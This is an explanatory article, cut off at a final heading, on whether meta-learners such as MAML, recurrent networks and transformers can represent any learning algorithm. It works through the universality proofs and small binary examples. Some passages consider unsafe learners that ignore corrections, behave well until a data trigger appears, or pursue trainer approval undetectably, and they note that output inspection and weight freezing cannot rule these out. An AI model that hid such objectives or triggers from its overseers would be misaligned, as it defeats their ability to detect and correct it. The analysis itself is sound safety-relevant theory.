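# Can meta-learners represent any learning algorithm, including unsafe ones?

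## What would it mean for a meta-learner to represent any learning algorithm?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning that trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones, usually from a handful of examples. An ordinary image classifier might learn only to tell cats from dogs, while a meta-learner trains on thousands of small sorting problems. Given five labelled pictures of each of two unfamiliar birds, the trained meta-learner can sort the next picture. Its training has produced a way of learning, which in many systems nobody explicitly programmed.

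Several theorems show that common kinds of meta-learner can, with the right parameters, imitate essentially any learning procedure. Finn and Levine (2017) proved one of these results in *Meta-Learning and Universality* and called a system with this property a universal learning procedure approximator. The procedures it can imitate include some that nobody wants, such as a learner that ignores corrections, or one that behaves well until its data contain a particular trigger. The theorems show only that parameters for such a learner exist. They don't show whether training would find them, whether an inspector could recognise the learner, or whether a designer could exclude it in advance.

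### Tasks, datasets and learning algorithms

*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels, a probability distribution $p$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of input and label, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how far a predicted label is from the true one. A predictor $f$ assigns a label to every input. Its risk on the task is its average loss, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)]$, with the pair $(x, y)$ drawn from $p$. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so a learner must learn from a dataset $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)\}$ of examples drawn from $p$.

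A learning algorithm $A$ is then a map from datasets to predictors, $f = A(D)$. It can also be written as a function $g(D, x^*)$ that goes straight from the dataset and a test input $x^*$ to a prediction. As Woerner and colleagues note, each form determines the other, since holding $D$ fixed in $g(D, x^*)$ leaves a function of $x^*$ alone, which is the predictor. The second form is more useful here because it turns a learning algorithm into an ordinary function of its inputs, and mathematicians have had theorems about neural networks and ordinary functions since the 1980s. Because this definition identifies the algorithm with the map, two machines that compute the same map by quite different steps count as one learning algorithm.

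A tiny case makes all this countable. Let the dataset hold a single example $(x, y)$ (the "one-shot" setting), and let $x$, $y$ and $x^*$ each be 0 or 1. There are then 8 possible inputs, and a learning algorithm assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ learning algorithms. Counting in the other form gives the same number. There are 4 possible datasets, and each leads to one of 4 predictors (always 0, always 1, copy the input, flip the input), which makes $4^4 = 256$. Here are two of the 256, written out in full:

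| $x$ | $y$ | $x^*$ | Repeat the label | Same input, same label; other input, other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What meta-training optimises

A meta-learner is a system with trainable parameters that takes a dataset for a new task and produces predictions, or a model, for that task. Meta-training, also called the outer loop, sets those parameters using many tasks. The inner loop is the learning on one new task. Once meta-training has fixed the parameters, the system runs one learning algorithm, called its learned learner.

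The outer loop has a score to improve, and the score is an average over tasks. If $\nu$ is the distribution from which the training tasks come, Woerner and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$R^{\text{Meta}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,[R_T(A(D))].$$

The algorithm learns a predictor from a dataset $D$ drawn from a random task $T$, and this quantity is the predictor's risk on $T$, averaged over draws of $T$ and $D$.

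Which learner does best under this formula depends heavily on the choice of tasks, even when the outer loop is the same. Suppose in the binary example that every task has a constant answer, always 0 or always 1, with both equally common. One labelled example then reveals the constant, and "repeat the label" makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that each task's answer is either always the input or always its opposite. Then the learner in the last column of the table makes no mistakes, and "repeat the label" is wrong whenever the test input differs from the training input. The average does not include a learner's behaviour on datasets that $\nu$ never produces.

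### Three families of meta-learner

Some meta-learners are a single network that takes in the whole dataset and a test input and outputs a prediction. Finn and Levine write this as $\hat y^* = g(D, x^*; \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ denotes the trained parameters. The network is typically recurrent, meaning that it processes the examples one at a time and updates an internal state, though newer systems use transformers, the design behind current language models. The inner loop does not change the parameters. A learning algorithm in the form $g(D, x^*)$ is a function of the dataset and the test input, so a network that can approximate any function of those inputs can approximate any learning algorithm, more or less by definition.

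Other designs have two parts. One network takes in the dataset and outputs or updates the weights of another model, which then makes the prediction: $\hat y^* = f(x^*; g(D; \varphi))$. Finn and Levine observe that passing the dataset through weights need not limit what the learner can represent, because the first network can copy the dataset into some of the weights it outputs and leave the rest of the computation to the second model, which needs at least two hidden layers to do it. Several versions deliberately use gradients averaged over the dataset rather than individual examples, so they can only represent learners that ignore the order of the examples.

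Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns only the starting weights $\theta$ of a model and leaves the inner loop to ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. With one step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights are $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(D, \theta)$ and the prediction is $f(x^*; \theta')$. Meta-training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the loss of the *adapted* model on fresh data from the same task, summed over tasks. Finn and Levine proved that MAML too is universal, under conditions on depth and on the loss function, even though a human chose its learning rule.

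Woerner and colleagues call MAML algorithm-explicit because its learning procedure is written in the code. They call a network that takes in the dataset and directly outputs predictions algorithm-implicit. Its learning procedure exists only as the behaviour of the trained parameters, so anyone inspecting the network can't read the procedure in its code.

### The universal approximation theorem

Claims about universal meta-learners lean on an older result about neural networks. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version with all its conditions. Take any continuous function $F$ of $d$ real variables, any compact (closed and bounded) region $K$, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

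$$N(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot v + b_j),$$

whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of $F(v)$ for every $v$ in $K$. For activation functions $\sigma$ that are piecewise continuous and locally bounded, this holds exactly when $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. All the activation functions in common use qualify.

The number $m$ of hidden units is chosen after the target function and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single $m$ works for all targets, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. His simplest construction shows where the size comes from. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds $\rho$, it divides the interval into about $\rho/\varepsilon$ cells and assigns one threshold unit to each breakpoint. Each unit switches on when the input passes its breakpoint and adds the change in the function since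 the previous one. The resulting staircase stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function. With $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about a hundred cells.

For learning algorithms, the variable $v$ is the entire pair $(D, x^*)$. Five examples of ten numbers each, with one-number labels, plus a test input of ten numbers, make 65 variables. Dividing the range of each variable into a hundred intervals would give a grid of $100^{65}$, or $10^{130}$, cells. The staircase therefore proves that the network exists but is useless for building it. Not every target needs such a large network, though. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any circuit of elementary operations that computes the target translates into a network whose depth, width and size follow from the circuit's. A learning algorithm with an efficient program therefore has a reasonably small network, whether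 or not the algorithm is desirable.

The remaining conditions also apply to learning algorithms. Continuity means that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the prediction. A learner that jumps at some threshold falls outside this form of the theorem, although the textbook notes that networks can still approximate discontinuous functions under weaker measures of error. Compactness means that the guarantee holds only within the region $K$. Other versions of the theorem have different conditions. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) fixes the width at the number of inputs plus the number of outputs plus two, and lets the depth grow instead. *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) keeps the number of neurons constant, but acknowledges that the size of the parameters in its construction may have to grow without bound as the error shrinks.

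None of this is a problem in the binary example, where eight hidden units are enough. Each row of the table has one threshold unit that switches on only for that row, and the unit's output weight equals the row's entry. The 256 ways of setting the eight output weights to 0 or 1 produce the 256 learning algorithms exactly.

### Four things that "universal" can mean

Writers on this subject use the word "universal" for largely unrelated properties. Woerner and colleagues complain that usage varies even within meta-learning, where some papers call systems universal although they accept only one size of input.

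The approximation theorem is about a family of networks. For any target, some network in the family comes close to it, but the size and weights have to be chosen for that target. Finn and Levine's universal learning procedure approximator is universal in this sense, with a learning algorithm as the target. Universality in this sense doesn't include a way to find the weights. Zhao makes the same point about deep learning in general. A trained network is useful only if its class contains a good predictor, the training algorithm can find it, and what training finds also works on new data. Approximation theorems address only the first of these conditions.

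In the theory of computation, a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a class of systems is Turing complete if it can compute everything that Turing machines can. Turing completeness concerns exact computation on strings of symbols of any length, whereas the approximation theorem concerns closeness to a continuous function on a bounded region. It doesn't account for how much computation an algorithm needs, as *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. For example, a Turing machine could learn by running every program of a given size on the training data and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This would be an excellent learning algorithm in theory, but it would need too much computation to run in practice. It also matters which system a proof shows to be complete. According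 to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), much of the literature on transformers constructs a new transformer for each maximum input length, which is a weaker result than constructing one transformer that handles all lengths.

A third property, which we might call programmability, is that a single network with fixed weights can run different algorithms depending on its input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is one transformer of finite size such that, for every computable function, some finite prompt makes that transformer compute it. The prompt contains a description of the function, and the transformer executes the description step by step. The proof lets the transformer write out its intermediate steps and assumes exact arithmetic. Similarly, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*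 (2025) constructs a fixed transformer that behaves like any network from a certain class once the prompt contains that network's weights. In the binary example, a programmable network would have eleven input bits, three for $x$, $y$ and $x^*$ and eight for the table that gives the output for each combination of those three. Its weights would be the same for all 256 learners. This matters for safety because whoever writes the input can choose the learning algorithm long after training has ended, whereas with a family of networks that choice is made by whoever trains the system.

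Practical universality, a term Woerner and colleagues introduce, is the only one of the four that concerns performance. Their definition uses a learning curve, which gives an algorithm's excess risk on a task (its expected risk minus the lowest achievable risk) as a function of the number $n$ of examples. An algorithm is valid for the task if its excess risk never rises as $n$ grows and converges to zero. It is practically universal if it is valid across a class of tasks that includes kinds of input or label absent from meta-training. The older statistical notion of universal consistency requires only that the excess risk vanish in the limit of infinite data, for every distribution, so it sets no requirement for learning from five examples.

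The evidence that meta-learners can meet this demanding standard is mixed. Woerner and colleagues meta-trained a transformer called TAIL on images alone, then tested it on other kinds of data. With five examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.6% accuracy and the genre of music with 55.3% accuracy. An earlier transformer-based meta-learner, GPICL, scored 50.9% and 20.0%, which is roughly chance. Yet on five-way problems from a collection of chest X-rays, TAIL reached only 23.7%, where guessing would give 20%. Woerner and colleagues describe TAIL both as a substantial advance towards practical universality and as a meta-learner that satisfies the formal properties they define. Accuracy with five examples per class cannot settle the second, stronger claim, because the definition concerns the whole learning curve.

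The approximation theorem is about whether a system can represent all 256 learners, while practical universality is about how well one of them performs. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a universal family can represent "Always output 0", a learner that never learns anything.

### What a safety constraint rules out

A safety constraint is a condition that a learned learner must meet, stated most simply as the set of learning algorithms that satisfy it. Suppose that $x^* = 1$ marks a request the learner must refuse, and that an output of 0 is a refusal. The rule "answer 0 whenever $x^*$ is 1" then fixes four of the eight entries in the table. The other four can take either value, so 16 of the 256 learning algorithms satisfy the rule and 240 break it. Both learners in the table above are among the 240, although each is the best possible learner for its own tasks.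 A family of networks that can represent all 256 algorithms can therefore represent all 240 that break the rule as well as the 16 that satisfy it.

The refusal rule is an output constraint, so anyone who sees the test input and the output can check it in each case without knowing anything else about the learner. Many of the things people want from a learning system can't be checked this way.

Some constraints concern how the learner responds to data, and to correction in particular. One such constraint requires that when the test input is the same as the input the learner has just seen, changing the label changes the answer. A learner that fails this ignores the label even when tested on the input that was labelled. Of the 256 learning algorithms, 64 pass. No single output can reveal a failure, because the requirement compares the learner's answers across two datasets. It also conflicts with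 the refusal rule. When $x$ and $x^*$ are both 1, the refusal rule requires the answer 0 whatever the label, while this constraint requires the answer to change with the label, so no learning algorithm satisfies both.

Other constraints limit which tasks the learner can learn. For example, a developer might want a language model that no collection of documents could turn into a competent designer of pathogens. In the binary case, the corresponding constraint is that no dataset may lead the learner to the predictor "flip the input". Each of the 4 datasets can then lead to any of the 3 remaining predictors, which leaves $3^4 = 81$ learning algorithms. Again, a single output can't show a violation. An output of 1 for $x^* = 0$ fits both the forbidden predictor and the harmless "always 1", and telling them apart requires the outputs for both test inputs from the same dataset. Adding the refusal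 rule leaves only one of the original 256 learners, which outputs 0 whatever the dataset and so learns nothing.

Constraints on the learner's objective are the hardest to place. Consider "repeat the label" again. One network could compute it by copying $y$ to the output. A second could score both possible outputs by how well they match the label and pick the higher-scoring one. A third could score them by how likely they are to earn the trainer's approval, which happens to favour the same output on all eight inputs. (Researchers call a learned algorithm that searches for high-scoring options in this way a mesa-optimizer.) All three networks have the same table, so they are the same learning algorithm under the definition of a learning algorithm as a map, and no set drawn from the 256 can include one and exclude another. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* similarly notes that several choices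 of architecture and weights typically produce the same function, so even a network's depth cannot be determined from the function it computes. A network's objective is at least as hard to determine this way. A constraint on objectives must therefore be a set of networks, weights included, and the universality theorems for meta-learners do not directly apply to it because they concern maps.

With only eight possible inputs, an inspector can try them all. If a network that matches labels and a network that seeks approval give the same outputs on all eight, their different objectives make no practical difference. But even if each of the 65 numbers in the earlier example were a single bit, a learner would have $2^{65}$ possible inputs, about 37 billion billion. An inspector can try only a tiny fraction of these, and the two networks may give different outputs on the rest.

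## How can a network learn without changing its weights?

An ordinary neural network learns by changing its weights. A recurrent network can also learn with fixed weights, because it can store information in its activations, the numbers that its units output, and feed them back into itself at the next step. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that work by adjusting weights. Their theorem is 27 years older than Finn and Levine's and applies to most of the networks and learning algorithms in use in 1990.

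*Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (Younger and Redd, 2010) states the theorem that for any network that learns by changing its weights, together with the algorithm that changes them, there is another network with constant weights that can learn every mapping the original can learn. The new network must be recurrent even if the original was not, because it must hold what it has learned in its signals. The proof relies on universal approximation, so it shows only that the network exists.

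Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without changing its weights. Freezing a deployed system's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it has stopped learning. Resetting the activations of a network that learns this way erases what it has learned, because it stores that information only in them.

### Turning a weight into an activation

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion for a network with a single weight $W$. A learning rule computes the new weight from the input, the output, an error signal and the old weight:

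$$W_{\text{new}} = f(x, y, \delta, W_{\text{old}}).$$

This $f$ is an ordinary function of four numbers, so some network approximates it. If that network's output feeds back into one of its own inputs, the current value of $W$ circulates in the loop as an activation. A unit that multiplies two activations, $x$ and $W$, replaces the original connection, which multiplied $x$ by a fixed weight. The added network's weights stay fixed and encode the update rule, and the loop stores the learned value of $W$.

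Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, describe the same equivalence in terms of dynamical systems. During training, a network's weights are variables that change according to equations with fixed coefficients. Whether to call such a variable a weight or an activation is partly a matter of convention. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) builds a large network out of small recurrent ones that share weights but keep separate activations. It avoids the confusion by using the terms "meta variables" and "learned variables".

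### A learner with one stored value

Suppose that every task is a straight line through the origin, $y = wx$, with a different slope $w$ each time. The learner stores an estimate $h$ of the slope, predicts $hx$, and after seeing the correct $y$ replaces $h$ with

$$h + r(y - hx)x.$$

This is gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - hx)^2$ with step size $r$. In the fixed-weight version, $h$ circulates in a loop whose weight is 1. The network multiplies $h$ by $x$ to get the prediction, subtracts the prediction from $y$, multiplies the resulting error by $x$, and adds this to $h$ through a connection of weight $r$. Here is what happens when $h$ starts at 0 and the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ repeats:

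| Examples seen | $h$ when $r = 0.5$ | $h$ when $r = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −4.75 |

The estimate approaches the true slope of 2 when $r = 0.5$, but moves further away at every step when $r = -0.5$. The theorem covers both networks, which differ only in the sign of one connection weight.

The size of $r$ matters as well as its sign. Each update multiplies the error $y - hx$ by $1 - rx^2$, so on a repeated example the error shrinks only if $rx^2$ lies between 0 and 2. When $r = 0.5$, this holds for nonzero inputs between −2 and 2. If every input in meta-training lay between −1 and 1, the learner would look sound. But if it then saw the example $x = 3$, $y = 6$ repeatedly, which comes from the same line of slope 2, its estimate would go from 0 to 9, then −22.5, then 87.75. The estimate diverges because of the new data alone, since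 the network's weights have not changed.

The universal approximation argument shows that a fixed-weight network can imitate a runaway learner well for any chosen number of steps, but not for unlimited time. Any approximation of the update rule makes a small error $\varepsilon$ at each step, which the loop carries forward. On the example $x = 1$ with $r = 0.5$, each update halves the earlier errors, so their total stays below $2\varepsilon$. With $r = -0.5$, earlier errors grow by 50% at each step, and $h$ eventually leaves any bounded region where the approximation holds.

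### Multiplying two activations

A standard unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and applies its activation function to the sum. When $h$ is a weight, $hx$ is one of these multiplications. But when $h$ is an activation, $h$ and $x$ both vary, and no weighted sum of them equals their product. The update rule also needs a product of two varying quantities, the error and $x$.

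One solution is to add units that multiply their inputs, which makes the network "high-order". *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) presented four such networks. The fixed weights of two of them encoded standard backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to change each weight to reduce the error. The other two used a more efficient rule, also based on gradient descent, which the researchers found by varying the wiring. All four networks learned functions from Boolean and continuous sets.

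Ordinary units can multiply too, at least approximately. Since $hx = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(h+x)^2 - (h-x)^2\right]$, a network that can approximate the square of one number on a bounded interval can approximate a product. Younger and Redd's general-purpose multiplier took 13 neurons and 30 connections, but the one for their optical hardware took only 2 neurons and 5 connections. That hardware represented an activation as a random train of light pulses, so an activation of 0.5 meant a pulse in about half of the time slots. If two trains are statistically independent, the fraction of slots in which both have a pulse is the product of their activations. For example, trains at 0.5 and 0.4 coincide in about 20% of slots.

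The optical work also kept the weights fixed for speed, since changing a weight in this hardware took milliseconds, whereas a signal passed through in nanoseconds. Younger and Redd's network PlanTran used 29 neurons and 100 connections to learn functions that a conventional network could learn with one adjustable weight. It needed 13 steps on average, about as many as ordinary backpropagation. These were small demonstrations, and software still did the summing and thresholding. To build the networks, Younger and Redd split backpropagation into subtasks, trained or designed a small network for each, and joined the pieces by hand.

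The 1999 networks tolerated disturbances to most of their weights, but the weights of the storage loops had to be accurate to within 0.5%. If a loop's weight is 0.995 instead of 1, a stored value that receives no corrections falls to 61% of its original size after 100 steps. If the weight is 1.005, the value grows to 165%.

### Finding the learner by training

In all these networks, a person had picked the learning algorithm and worked out how to put it into the weights. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used training to do both. They regarded a recurrent network with random weights as already having a learning algorithm, though a very poor one. Because the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, adjusting them by gradient descent can improve the algorithm.

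Many meta-learners still use a setup much like the one Hochreiter and colleagues used. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous one, and had to predict the answer for the new input. They withheld the current answer because the network could have copied it to the output. After a run of examples from one function, they reset the activations and moved on to another. The network could score well only by working out each new function from its examples.

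They first compared several recurrent networks on the 14 Boolean functions of two inputs that a single neuron can compute (all 16 except "exactly one is true" and its opposite). Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded. It has built-in storage loops of weight 1 and gates that control what enters them. Its mean squared error on test sequences was 0.038, compared with 0.21 for a fully recurrent network trained by a different method. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. The failed networks had between 10 and 20 hidden units and the LSTM had 12, counting its memory cells, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights then learned unfamiliar quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples each.

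Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell then looked inside the trained networks. The one trained on all 16 Boolean functions had given each function its own binary code across four memory cells. It had apparently learned to identify which of the 16 functions it was seeing. This method is quick but, as they acknowledged, works only for small sets of functions. In the network for quadratic functions, one signal shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, which they believed gave early errors more influence. They could only partly describe the learning algorithms that training had produced, because it is very difficult to extract the rules encoded in a recurrent network's weights. Transformers that learn in context are later examples of learning with fixed weights.

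### Any program, given unlimited precision and time

Cotter and Conwell's theorem is about imitating an existing network and its learning rule. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) covers every algorithm a computer can run. It proves that a recurrent network with a finite number of units and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, in a number of steps proportional to the machine's own. The units use the function $\sigma(z)$, which equals $z$ between 0 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it.

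A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while the network has a fixed number of units. The proof therefore stores the tape in the digits of the activations. It cuts the tape at the reading position into two stacks and writes each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with a 1 on top and a 0 beneath it becomes

$$q = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{13}{16}.$$

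The network reads the top symbol by computing $\sigma(4q - 2) = \sigma(1.25) = 1$. It removes that symbol by computing $4q - 3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$, the code for a stack holding a single 0. To add a symbol, it divides $q$ by 4 and adds $\tfrac{1}{4}$ or $\tfrac{3}{4}$.

None of these operations multiplies two activations. To choose between operations, Siegelmann and Sontag add a negative input that pushes the unwanted result below zero, where $\sigma$ turns it into 0, so the network doesn't have to multiply each result by 0 or 1. This construction refuted Pollack's earlier conjecture that networks need products of activations to be universal.

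They estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a network to simulate a universal Turing machine, which takes a program as part of its input. Such a network is programmable in the sense given earlier.

The theorem assumes that activations have unlimited precision and that the network can run for as long as the computation requires. The precision must be unlimited because every symbol on a stack takes up another two bits of an activation, but no physical machine can provide this. Under these assumptions, as Siegelmann and Sontag point out, no procedure can decide for every network whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0, because that would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The question becomes decidable if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, since the network then has finitely many states.

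### Random weights and trained biases

The fixed weights in these constructions contain the learning algorithm, so they are far from arbitrary. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) asked what a network can represent if its weights are random and only its biases can be set. A bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, written $b_j$ in the approximation theorem above.

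They proved that such networks are still universal approximators, but the guarantee is now probabilistic. If the single hidden layer is wide enough for the target, then with probability as close to 1 as one likes, a network with random weights has a setting of its biases that brings it within the tolerance. The activation function must meet a few conditions, chiefly that it outputs exactly 0 below some threshold, as ReLU does.

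The proof starts from an ordinary network that approximates the target. In a sufficiently wide random layer, some units will happen to have nearly the same weights as the units of that network. The biases of those units can then take the required values, and strongly negative biases switch off all the others. The proof's construction needs an enormously wide layer. A unit with ten inputs and one output has 11 weights, and if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being close enough, only one random unit in $10^{22}$ will match. Williams and colleagues say that the proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude.

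Their experiments needed far fewer units. They used a network with 32,000 hidden units and a single set of random weights, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most of the tasks, this did about as well as full training, which adjusted roughly 25 million parameters in a network of the same size. But in some recurrent networks, the scale of the random weights mattered. When the recurrent weights were too small, training the biases failed to reproduce a standard oscillator. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters were not sensitive to the initial scale.

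A bias works like a constant input to a unit, so the theorem shows how much a network's inputs can control what it computes. Cotter and Conwell had already argued in 1991 that variable thresholds in the hidden layer are enough for universal approximation. But neither result shows that a network with random weights can learn by itself. In the 2024 experiments, ordinary gradient descent set the biases from outside the network. To set them itself, the network would need extra circuitry that computes suitable biases from the data and holds them as activations. That circuitry would contain the learning algorithm, and the theorem gives no reason to expect random weights to supply it.

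## Can plain gradient descent represent any learning algorithm?

MAML trains only the starting weights and always learns by ordinary gradient descent, whereas a recurrent network can learn any update rule, including gradient descent. One might therefore expect recurrent networks to represent more learning algorithms than MAML can. The universal approximation theorem doesn't settle whether they do, because it applies to functions of a network's inputs, and a MAML model receives the training label only through the gradient, not as an input.

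Finn and Levine proved that MAML loses no expressive power if the network is deep enough. For any continuous target $g(x, y, x^*)$ on a compact region and any tolerance, there is a deep ReLU network with suitable starting weights that can approximate the target after one gradient step on the single example $(x, y)$. Its prediction for $x^*$ then lies within the tolerance of $g(x, y, x^*)$. The result requires a nonzero step size and a loss function whose gradient reflects the label.

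### A model with one adjustable weight

A tiny model shows why this is possible. Suppose each task has a constant answer $y$, either 1 or −1. The model predicts $F(w)$, where $w$ is the only weight that the inner loop changes, and $F$ is a fixed curve that passes through the origin with slope 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - F(w))^2$ and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step from $w = 0$ gives

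$$w' = 0 + 0.1\,(y - F(0))\,F'(0) = 0.1y.$$

The weight now holds a scaled copy of the label, and the model predicts $F(0.1y)$. Only the height and slope of $F$ at 0 affected the step, so the rest of the curve can have any shape. If $F(0.1) = 1$ and $F(-0.1) = -1$, the model has learned the right answer. A model with $F(0.1) = -1$ and $F(-0.1) = 1$ starts from the same weight and takes the same step, but it gives the wrong answer every time.

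A gradient step reliably reduces the loss only if it is small enough, and the step in the second model raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. But smaller steps wouldn't necessarily fix the model. Suppose its curve rises with slope 1 until $w = 0.05$ and then falls to −1 at $w = 0.1$. For the label 1, many tiny steps would take $w$ to about 0.05 and leave it there, with a prediction of 0.05, even though the correct prediction is at $w = -0.1$, on the other side of the starting point.

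### How the proof works

The full proof must also store the training input and combine it with the test input. Finn and Levine use a network of the form

$$f(\cdot\,;\theta) = f_{\text{out}}\big(W_1 W_2 \cdots W_N\,\phi(\cdot)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a network that turns an input into features, the $W_i$ are square weight matrices, and $f_{\text{out}}$ is a network that produces the output. ReLU units pass positive numbers through unchanged. Finn and Levine therefore keep the numbers in the middle layers from going negative, so that these layers act as plain matrix multiplications.

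A single weight matrix would not be enough. For one training example, its gradient is the outer product of the error signal coming back from the output and the activations coming forward from the input. This product has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of one row. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 199 numbers are enough to describe any rank-1 change to it.

The gradient step makes a rank-1 change to each matrix in a chain of $N$ matrices, so the change in their product is a sum of $N$ terms and can have rank up to $N$. (Finn and Levine assume that the step size $\alpha$ is small and drop the terms in $\alpha^2$ and higher powers.) Before the step, a single matrix could compute the same function as the chain, so the extra layers matter only because they let the product respond to a gradient in more ways.

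To keep $x$, $y$ and $x^*$ from interfering with one another, the proof uses matrices $W_i$ that each have three blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives the chain three separate channels. The top channel carries the features of the current input, the middle channel is empty before the gradient step, and the bottom channel holds a single number, $\theta_b$.

The error signal, which contains the label, travels back through the middle and bottom channels only. Since each weight change is an error signal times an activation, the step creates new connections from the top channel to the middle one, with strengths that depend on both $x$ and $y$. When the test input arrives, its features flow through these connections, and the middle channel ends up holding

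$$\bar z^* = -\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, e(y)\, k_i(x, x^*).$$

Here $e(y)$ is a linear function of the label, and $k_i(x, x^*)$ is a single number, the inner product of transformed features of $x$ and $x^*$. The matrices $A_i$ and the functions $k_i$ depend on the starting weights, so whoever sets those weights can choose $A_i$ and $k_i$.

The output network works as a switch. While the middle channel is empty, as it is when the model processes the training example, $f_{\text{out}}$ applies a linear function that serves only to send the label back. Once the middle channel holds something, $f_{\text{out}}$ applies another network, $h_{\text{post}}$, to its contents. The adapted model is therefore

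$$f(x^*;\theta') = h_{\text{post}}\Big(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, e(y)\, k_i(x, x^*)\Big).$$

The remaining step is to show that the sum can hold everything about $x$, $y$ and $x^*$. Finn and Levine divide the range of $x$ into $J$ cells and the range of $x^*$ into $L$ cells, and assign one term of the sum to each pair of cells. They choose weights that make $k_i$ equal to 1 when $x$ and $x^*$ fall in the $i$-th pair, and roughly 0 otherwise. They make $e(y)$ a stack of $JL$ copies of the label $y$, and each $A_i$ keeps only the $i$-th copy. The sum is then a vector that is close to zero everywhere except for one copy of $y$, and the position of that copy identifies the cells of $x$ and $x^*$.

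In the earlier binary example, where $x$ and $x^*$ are each 0 or 1, this vector has four entries. An ordinary universal network can turn such a vector into any desired output, so choosing $h_{\text{post}}$ completes the proof.

The number $\theta_b$ in the bottom channel breaks a symmetry. If the model computed the features of $x$ and $x^*$ in the same way, swapping the two would leave every $k_i$ unchanged. With the same training label, the adapted model would then give the same output whether it trained on 0 and was tested on 1 or trained on 1 and was tested on 0. It could not represent a learner that repeats the label in the first case and reverses it in the second. Finn and Levine therefore treat $\theta_b$ as an extra input whose value is a trainable parameter. It starts at 0 and the gradient step moves it away from 0, so $\phi$ can put the features of $x$ in one half of its output before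 the step and those of $x^*$ in the other half afterwards.

### The size of the construction

The proof needs one linear layer for each pair of cells, plus two more whose terms the proof makes negligible. The binary example takes $2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$ linear layers. If the learner sees one number $x$ with one label, and $x^*$ is also a single number, dividing each range into 10 cells requires $10 \times 10 + 2 = 102$ linear layers. Each is 121 units wide because it must carry 100 copies of the label, 20 features and $\theta_b$. The linear layers alone have about 1.5 million weights.

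Like the staircase described earlier, this construction proves existence but is useless as a design, because the number of cells multiplies with every extra input variable. Images of 28 by 28 pixels would require about $10^{472}$ layers even with only two brightness levels per pixel. Some starting weights are also extreme, around 1,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$, because the construction divides by the small constant $\varepsilon$.

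Finn and Levine call this proof simple but inefficient, and expect that much more efficient ones exist.

### Several training examples

With $K$ examples, the inner loop averages their gradients, so the sum inside $h_{\text{post}}$ also becomes an average over the examples. The theorem for $K$ examples therefore covers only learning algorithms that ignore the order of the data. MAML with one such gradient step can't represent a learner that prioritizes the latest correction over earlier ones, unless each input includes its position in the sequence.

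For labels that come from a fixed list, the average records how often each combination of input and label occurred. Continuous labels also require the assumption that no two examples share the same input. Otherwise, the labels 1 and 3 at one input would give the same average as the labels 2 and 2.

### Which loss functions qualify

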